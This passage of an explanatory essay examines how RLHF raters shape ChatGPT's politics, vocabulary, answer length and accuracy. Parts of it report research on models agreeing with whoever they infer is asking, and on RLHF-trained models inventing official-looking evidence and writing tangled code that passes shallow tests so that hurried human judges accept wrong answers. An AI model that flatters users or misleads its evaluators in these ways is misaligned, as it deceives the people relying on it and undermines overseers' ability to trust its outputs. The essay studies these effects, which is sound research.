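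Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the original pretrained models. It persisted when they trained reward models on identical data with identical settings. The comparisons used words about values, not opinions on policy, and the reward models do not come from OpenAI. Still, the raters' judgements were the same in each comparison, so they cannot explain the difference in values.

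### A political lean from factual data

Developers also train models to be truthful, which could tilt their politics if true statements and left-leaning ones have something in common. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this by training reward models on facts alone. They used four datasets: scientific facts, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. Each example paired a true statement with a false one, and the reward model learned to score the true one higher, without anyone judging which answer was more pleasant, fair or helpful.

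The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They had trained models of three sizes on each of the four datasets, and in 11 of the 12 cases the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually favored the left-leaning statements more.

Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the lean but left the cause open. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. They also looked for patterns of style, such as frequent use of "not" in both false and right-leaning statements, by training a simple model that uses only short runs of words. This model showed no similar lean on three of the datasets, but it did on the one made up of facts written by language models, so style may explain the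 lean there.

The left lean may be partly due to some left-leaning statements being better supported, for instance about the climate, where the lean was strong. That can't fully explain it, because the lean was also strong on labour unions, where most of the dispute is about values, while right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. The base models could also have contributed, since the reward models started from them.

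The experiment shows that a reward model can come to lean left even when raters express no preferences about politics or style, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT's lean arose this way. Fulay and colleagues also tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and all three leaned left, so preference data may well have a separate effect.

### Do multiple-choice questions measure a model's opinions?

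All of this assumes that a model's choice of survey answer is evidence of its values. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) doubt this. They examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models used prompts that forced the model to pick an answer.

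When Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing the models to choose an answer, the models mostly didn't choose one. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. In a sample of 100 invalid answers from ten models, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% argued both sides. In some of the prompts that forced a choice, the user claimed that they would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, if the model did not choose. A position obtained that way is weak evidence of what users normally read.

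Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing that sex outside marriage is usually immoral to disagreeing when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. Rewording the prompt could move its overall position on the test's chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Santurkar and colleagues forced a choice in their calculations by ignoring every continuation except the answer letters. They repeated the analysis with other prompts and a different order of options, and report that the results held. They concede that it is an open question whether the lean would carry over to conversation.

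Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found a problem more damaging to the score itself. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When they averaged over different orders of the answer options, base models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question.

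An even spread of answers is closest to the answers of whichever group is most evenly divided, as the 0.83 in the worked example illustrates. On Pew's questions, the most evenly divided groups include low earners, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that base models seemed to resemble. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found poorly represented, give the least even answers. This probably refutes the idea that base models hold the opinions of poorer Americans.

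Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could be an artefact too. Their argument is less convincing for text-davinci-003, because its answers were far from evenly spread and its approval of Biden is hard to attribute to a bias towards the option labelled A. But if the base model's apparent starting position was an artefact, the measured size of the shift is unreliable even where its direction is right.

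The usual reply is that different tests show the same lean. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass this way, citing a 2024 study by David Rozado that found the same direction of lean across many questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly fit this, because the two models they tested with reworded prompts always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. Evidence also comes from models' ordinary prose. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how models discussed contentious topics.

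I find the reply persuasive about which way a model leans, but not about how far. It also addresses only left and right. A second questionnaire like the Political Compass can confirm that a model leans left, but it can't show whether the model's answers resemble those of graduates.

### Opinions in reward models

If raters' views enter a model through the reward model, it makes sense to look for them there. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven open reward models 493 of the Pew questions with each possible answer, and converted the scores into a distribution of opinions. These opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education, the opposite of what the educated-rater theory predicts.

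Two of the seven reward models appear to be the same ones that leaned left in the tests by Fulay and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Fulay and colleagues checked which of two opposed statements scored higher, while Elle compared how answers were spread across all the options. If the options have similar scores, the conversion produces a nearly even spread. The least educated Southerners may then rank as the closest match for the reason that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give, rather than because raters shared their opinions.

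The seven reward models' rankings of education groups were also less alike than their rankings by income, age or political party. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.42 for education and 0.91 for income, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The education rankings are therefore weak evidence for any claim about the schooling of the people who supplied the preferences.

### OpenAI's own test

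OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded its models' answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without good reason.

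The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal wording increased it more than strongly conservative wording did. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, which keeps that figure low. If one response in a hundred was about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

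The format is much closer to what users do than a Pew questionnaire, but the test measures how well the models follow OpenAI's rules on objectivity, and one of the models under test does the grading. Anthropic, which tests Claude with pairs of requests, also assesses its own models. An answer could present two sides fairly and still reflect a graduate's view of which two sides are worth presenting. OpenAI does not compare the answers with the opinions of any group of people, so the results neither support nor undermine the claim about educated raters.

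### When the model is told who is asking

The best recent independent test is Törnberg and Schimmel's *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). They gave six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass, a Pew questionnaire that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's polls. All six leaned left on all three. On the 293 poll questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 75% to 82% of the time. An even spread of answers would not produce a lean on the Political Compass, so the lean is not just the artefact that affected earlier work.

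The researchers then added one sentence in which the user identified as a conservative Republican. On a set of 500 partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. GPT-5 was among the models that moved furthest, and it crossed from the left half of the Political Compass to the right. GPT-4o also moved right but stayed on the left half. When the user identified as a progressive Democrat, the answers were only a little further left than the default, partly because there was less room to move. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had found that asking a model to answer as a member of some group changed its answers only modestly.

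Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the default question already implies a certain kind of user. When they asked the models to describe the person behind it, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time. The researchers do not treat these reports as a reliable account of how the models work. They accept that the left lean under the default prompt is real, but claim it depends partly on who the model infers is asking.

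A model that agrees with whoever is asking may have learned to do so from raters who liked agreement, and people without a degree may like it as much as people with one. Part of the lean in opinion tests could then arise because the model tends to agree with the user and predicts that the user is an academic.

Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models with Democrats and Republicans. They did not compare them with graduates and non-graduates, or try a user who mentions having left school at 16. The main evidence on the educational lean of OpenAI's language models is still the 2023 scores, in which the largest gap between education groups for text-davinci-003 was 0.032.

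## Style: why ChatGPT wrote "delve"

A model's vocabulary is easier to measure than its opinions, because anyone can count words. By early 2024 many readers had noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. Hern's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024), a Guardian newsletter from that April, traced the habit to the people who gave the model feedback. Hern argued that AI companies outsource this work to English-speaking countries with low wages, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. In his account, the workers' language went into the training examples, producing a system that "writes slightly like an African".

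If Hern is right, the raters' background clearly affected ChatGPT's writing, though through their dialect rather than their education. For the explanation to hold, Nigerians must use "delve" more than others do, Nigerians must have rated or written ChatGPT's answers, and their feedback must have made the word more frequent. Hern gives no figures for Nigerian usage, and the only worker he names is a content moderator in Kenya. Willison (2024), who shared the theory on his blog, connected it with a recent quarrel on Twitter, where many Nigerians took offence after the American author Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing. Their reaction suggests that the word is ordinary in Nigerian formal English, but it doesn't show how much more common it is there.

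### The surge in scientific abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of the surge in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, using a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths in the pandemic. They took 15.1 million English abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the predicted share with the actual one.

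"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as the trend predicted, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Words that are already common cannot increase by such large factors, so the researchers also measured the difference in percentage points. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

In 2024, 454 words passed the researchers' threshold for unusual growth, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words were about content, such as "respiratory", while nearly all the 2024 words were about style, and two thirds of those style words were verbs. Kobak and colleagues grouped the style words into two sets, one of 291 rarer words and one of 10 common ones. Both sets gave almost the same estimate, that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the year's abstracts.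 The true share is probably higher, because the estimate misses processed abstracts that contain none of these words.

The method cannot identify which model a scientist used, or distinguish pasted text from a word the scientist picked up by reading. Authors also edit, and native speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that models overuse, which could explain why the estimate was about 5% for Britain and Australia but about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. The factor of 28 therefore shows how far "delves" spread in published science, but measuring how often ChatGPT writes it would require testing ChatGPT directly.

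### What the training text and the dialects show

Juzek and Ward (2024) did so in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. They picked out 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had surged in PubMed for no obvious reason, and counted them in other collections of text. The table gives some of these counts per million words.

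| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | PubMed | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| delve | 19.5 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| underscore | 18.1 | 1,365.1 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 1.5 |

ChatGPT-3.5 wrote "delves" in roughly one of every 27 abstracts, more than 500 times the average rate in PubMed. The word was far less common in all of the collections, so it's unlikely that the model was just reproducing a word common in its pretraining text. A few of the 21 words don't fit this argument well. "Boasts", for example, was more common in the news texts than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

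The overused words also changed quickly. GPT-4o mini, a later model, used "delves" an eighth as often but "underscore" 75 times as often. Juzek and Ward mention several possible reasons, including that OpenAI deliberately corrected the model and that raters had grown tired of "delve".

To test the Nigerian theory, they searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found no variety in which the 21 words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. If a word occurred once per million words elsewhere and three times per million in Nigerian English, a Nigerian sample of a million words would still contain it at most once about a fifth of the time. Hern was also writing about business English, which may be a small part of such a collection.

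Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the network's design or the choice of algorithms caused the overuse, though they suspect that these and the training data had some influence. They could not examine the demonstrations OpenAI used for fine-tuning, which are secret. They also did not test whether asking for scientific prose is enough to bring out such words.

### Llama before and after human feedback

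OpenAI has not released the base model behind ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama, which comes in versions with and without feedback training. They measured how predictable abstracts were for each version of Llama 2, using per-word entropy, where lower means more predictable. For the base model, ChatGPT's abstracts (1.633) were slightly less predictable than those written by people (1.616). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable (0.886 against 1.051). The two versions have the same architecture, so the change must come from later training. But the measure covers whole abstracts, so it can't show that "delve" and similar words were responsible, and with Llama 3 the chat version's gap shrank to under 0.01.

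In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, the base model and one with feedback training, and counted the words each used to continue them. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the version with feedback training, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The 0.6 is about one use in the whole sample, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. Of 32 words that other researchers had named as typical of AI writing, 28 were more common in the version with feedback training.

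This is good evidence that the habit arises after pretraining, but weaker evidence about raters, because Llama's later training also included demonstrations and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider feedback the most plausible cause, since nobody has linked the other steps to overused words. Meta and OpenAI also may not have used the same raters, although their models overuse many of the same words.

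### Do people prefer these words?

If feedback is the cause, people should prefer answers that contain the words. In the 2024 study, 201 people in India chose between pairs of abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. Overall, they slightly preferred the plain versions, but the difference could easily be chance. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, they preferred the plain version by a significant margin. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with AI. The researchers had also made ChatGPT include the words, which probably made some of those abstracts worse.

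For the 2025 study, they had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts without telling it which words to use. They paired versions of similar length, one with many of the words that became more common after Llama's feedback training and one with few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, and 90% of the recruits were from Africa. They excluded almost half of the participants as careless, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

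Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, and it is under a simple test that treats every rating as independent. But each person rated up to 20 pairs, and some people may generally like such words. The researchers' other analysis allows for this, and the figures they report imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The preference is then only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split. If raters had no preference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The p-value they report for this analysis tests whether the preference differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%.

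The experiment also didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or any other word on their 2024 list. They wanted to avoid a backlash against famous AI words, but the results show signs of one anyway. In pairs where "nuanced" appeared, the wordier version won only 46.6% of the time. People who have read ChatGPT's prose for years are a poor substitute for the raters of 2022, who hadn't been exposed to it.

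No British or American group judged the same pairs, so even a firm preference among African participants would not show that dialect caused it. Juzek and Ward suggest other explanations. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so the model may have picked up younger people's vocabulary. Or raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case hurried raters anywhere would reward those words.

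### Were Nigerians among the raters?

The known nationalities give Hern's theory little support. Among the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey, the only African was one Zimbabwean (5%). The Kenyan workers at Sama did not write or rank ChatGPT's answers. But the survey missed about half of InstructGPT's team, and there is no survey of the raters for ChatGPT's launch, so Nigerians may well have been among the raters. Tech Policy Press' *How AI hype masks the exploitation of African workers* describes interviews with people in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya who train language models "like ChatGPT", but it does not establish that any of them worked on ChatGPT itself.

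Hern's account of how ChatGPT picked up "delve" is also doubtful. He suggests that workers supplied examples in their own English, but InstructGPT's demonstrations came to only about 620,000 tokens. At Wikipedia's rate for all forms of the verb, they would contain one or two uses. Even if every worker used it three times as often, the model would have seen only about five. It more likely learned the word from a preference that raters expressed through many thousands of rankings.

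ChatGPT's command of Nigerian English is poor. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), a discussion among scholars of world Englishes, reports that ChatGPT produced Nigerian Pidgin, a different language, when asked for a Nigerian English version of an academic text. This makes the broader idea that ChatGPT writes like an African hard to accept. It doesn't refute Hern, though, since a model could learn a few words from Nigerian raters without learning to label them as Nigerian.

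OpenAI probably has most of the data that would settle the question. It could count "delve" in the output of the GPT-3.5 base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, to find which stage increased its use most. If it recorded each rater's country with the rankings, it could also check whether Nigerian raters chose answers containing "delve" more often than other raters judging the same answers. Outsiders could help by collecting much more Nigerian business writing from before ChatGPT's launch, and by asking people in Nigeria, Britain and the United States to judge the same pairs of answers. For now, feedback training is a likely cause of the overuse, but it hasn't been shown that Nigerian dialect explains it.

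### How a slight preference for length grows

There is firmer evidence about length, which OpenAI itself blamed partly on its trainers when it launched ChatGPT. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed the preference for long answers through each stage of training. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters and three public datasets of preferences:

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after RLHF |
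|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | OpenAI's contractors | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | Users' votes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | Automatic labels for model-written answers | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

WebGPT's contractors chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time. Yet the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that rose steeply with length, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after this training and found that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

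Part of the explanation is how reward models learn. Most of the comparisons were hard for the reward model, so it gave the two answers similar scores. The longer answer had won in most of the few comparisons where the scores moved far apart, so the model learned mainly to favor length. It then scored longer answers well above shorter ones in pairs where the shorter answer was better.

Reinforcement learning exaggerates the preference further. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the idealised formula given earlier raises the raters' odds to the 25th power. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a 55.7% preference among raters would make it almost certain to give the one they prefer. Even the 52.4% preference for AI-sounding words, if it is real, would become a probability of about 92%. Raters may therefore give a model a strong habit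 without noticing their own preference.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers. That preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text but won only 48% of the time.

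The three datasets also bear on whether educated raters cause the bias toward long answers. The bias was weakest in WebGPT, whose contractors OpenAI's researchers described as generally highly educated, and strongest in the dataset whose labels did not come from human raters. The questions differed between datasets, so this does not show that education protects against the bias, but the bias can clearly arise without educated raters.

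The bias toward length was hard to correct. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on the technical questions, where answers became shorter than before RLHF and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model became barely better than guessing, and on RLCD its scores still rose with length. Tripling the penalty weight kept WebGPT's answers to 120 tokens, but they lost to the standard ones more often than they won.

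### Dashes, corrections and goblins

Formatting can spread in the same way. Juzek and Ward cite research in which slight differences in raters' preferences for bold type or emojis led to large differences in a model's output. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) applies this idea to the em dash, which many readers now see as a sign of AI writing. It counts 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.09 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 6.95 for DeepSeek V3 and none for Meta's Llama models. It attributes the differences to RLHF and suggests that raters are disproportionately technical workers who like clear, structured prose.

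That is close to the theory that educated raters shaped ChatGPT's style, but these counts can't confirm it. The models also differ in their pretraining text, demonstrations and rating instructions, and nobody has published the backgrounds of all four groups of raters. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which studies the growing use of the dash in medical preprints, allows that the habit could also come from heavily edited professional prose in the training text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines sentences that deny one thing in order to assert another. It names marketing copy on the web as a cause and RLHF as probably the decisive one, but acknowledges that this is an inference and that it did not compare a base model with a tuned one.

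Developers have started to correct such habits directly. According to *The Last Fingerprint*, Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had responded to users' preferences by adjusting how often ChatGPT uses em dashes. OpenAI also instructs its current reviewers to mark down emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT's present style is therefore a poor guide to what raters like, because it partly reflects users' complaints and the work of staff who act on them.

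OpenAI has explained why ChatGPT began to mention goblins so often. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which makes them nearly 80 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without such creatures, and found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style consistently scored the answers with creatures higher.

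The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality through a feedback loop in training. This can happen, for example, through supervised fine-tuning, for which OpenAI uses ideal answers written by "humans or existing models" (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a word that a model overuses appears in those answers, the next model will imitate it even if no rater ever favoured it. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

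## Accuracy: the errors that raters miss

Factual errors are easier to miss than a mention of a goblin. A rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice that an answer gives the wrong dose of a drug. The reward model learns from the rater's choices, so it learns what looked right to the rater. If a false answer looked better than a true one, training will make similar answers more common.

Suppose a model can give either a correct but plain answer or a wrong but polished one. Raters who notice the error always choose the correct answer. Of those who miss it, 70% choose the polished one. If half of the raters notice the error, the correct answer gets all of their votes and 30% of the rest, or 65% overall. The table applies the formula given earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

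| Raters who notice the error | Raters who prefer the correct answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% | 38% |
| 50% | 65% | 78% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% |

Training breaks even on accuracy when about 29% of raters notice the error. If fewer do, it makes the model less accurate, even though every rater chose honestly. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not help, because they would miss the same errors.

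### Confident wording

A confident tone can keep raters from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers assertive, cautious, simple or complex. Crowdworkers on Prolific, all native English speakers, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of those answers themselves.

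| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked three times as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious answers. The true error rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only roughly 50 to 60 answers per style. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have biased their counts. But the crowdworkers clearly missed most errors, and they marked the fewest in the answers that sounded most certain. Complex language had little effect on how many errors they marked.

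The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Combining the raters' verdicts may also have hidden some errors. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict among four raters, so an error that only one of them noticed did not count.

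That earlier part compared error marks with overall quality scores from a separate group of crowdworkers. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such scores would penalize a model more for declining a question than for inventing an answer. OpenAI's early instructions to InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first, which would have pushed in the same direction.

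Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, the only one of the models trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. They distinguish three things that developers often treat as the same: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how highly a reward model scores it.

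One of the two tasks was reading comprehension. A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes, so they could only search it for the relevant lines.

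The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. For both tasks, the researchers removed candidates who did badly in a trial and paid a bonus for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
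|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: people's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: general preferences from a public chatbot site | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. After training with the first kind of reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. They put in at least as much effort as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

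The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as official-looking statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One such program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

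### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The model that wrote the arguments received only the passage's first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When the researchers repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which suggests that it was no longer choosing answers based on whether they were correct.

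They then repeated the version with the general reward, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose. They did not repeat the other versions or the study with human judges.

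Wen's team replied to the critique in another version of it, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many developers shorten their training texts, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some rating work, but a person with three minutes can still look up one quotation, which these reward models could not do.

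The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but they dispute how much this experiment shows about ordinary training. Their objection is strongest for the reading task. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result. The figures for the human judges still show that educated people in a hurry can accept most wrong answers if the arguments are good enough.

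### General education

Most of the Upwork judges were in education or worked with words, but the trained model persuaded them easily. Wen and colleagues did not compare them with people who had less schooling, so the experiment can't show whether their education protected them a little or not at all.

Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, made a comparison of this kind with a dataset called POPQUORN. They recruited 459 people who matched the American population in age, sex and race, and gave them ten passages each. For each passage, participants were given a question and had to highlight the answer or recognise that it wasn't there. Their F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the reference answer they highlighted with how little else they included. If the reference answer is "1989" and someone highlights "late autumn 1989", they include the whole answer,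 but only one of their three words is correct, so their F1 is 0.5.

After allowing for age, gender and race, people with a graduate degree scored 0.060 higher than those whose education ended at high school. People with a college degree scored 0.027 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Age made a bigger difference. Participants aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than the youngest group.

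Even the small advantage for graduate degrees is less certain than it looks. The analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others but apparently treated each person's ten answers as unrelated, which overstates the precision of the result. Participants often found the right answer but highlighted too many words, so part of the advantage may come from neater highlighting. Pei and Jurgens also examined 50 answers by hand and found 8 in which the participants were right and the reference answer was wrong.

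The task was also easier than rating a chatbot in one respect, because the passage contained everything a participant needed. A rater who reads ChatGPT's answer about a tax rule has no such passage, and wouldn't have learned the rule from a master's degree in history. When other participants rated how offensive online comments were, education made no significant difference. This evidence suggests that graduates would read a little more accurately than school-leavers, but that using them as raters would probably improve ChatGPT's accuracy only slightly.

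### Knowledge of the subject

OpenAI's research on code reviews suggests that raters who know the subject can still miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT reviewed programs containing errors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, yet language models caught many more of the bugs.

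The researchers give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, in order of importance. The contractors made too few comments, they sometimes lacked specialised knowledge that a task needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. Even for experienced programmers, knowing the language was not always enough. But thoroughness mattered more than specialised knowledge, and a specialist who stops looking too early will also miss bugs.

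Medicine is a good test of how much experts agree. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions by having physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these decisions, about two per case, by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The paper also cites agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model that graded the answers.

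InstructGPT's contractors, who needed no medical training, agreed with one another about as often as the physicians did. The two rates can't be compared directly, because the contractors chose between whole answers while the physicians judged one criterion at a time. Physicians still disagree with one another, however, and HealthBench calls this "inherent in the exercise" because they hold different views on what makes a good response.

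Physicians agree more when they only have to judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers from five language models, and pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because for two of the models fewer than 17% of the answers were correct. Two people who each marked 85% of answers wrong at random would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians averaged 0.612. When they rated how difficult the questions were, their agreement was only 0.208 on a similar scale.

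A Chinese test, *ClinConsensus* (2026), compares two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions each and also finds substantial but uneven agreement. The hardest answers to judge were often broadly plausible but omitted something important, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. One physician may assume that a reader would understand this, while another, who may know the medicine equally well, marks the answer down.

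These figures all measure agreement between physicians, so they don't show how many errors physicians catch that other raters would miss. To measure that, a study would need to have physicians and laypeople judge the same answers, some with known errors. Physicians can also agree and be wrong, for example if they all learned the same outdated advice.

### CriticGPT and human reviewers

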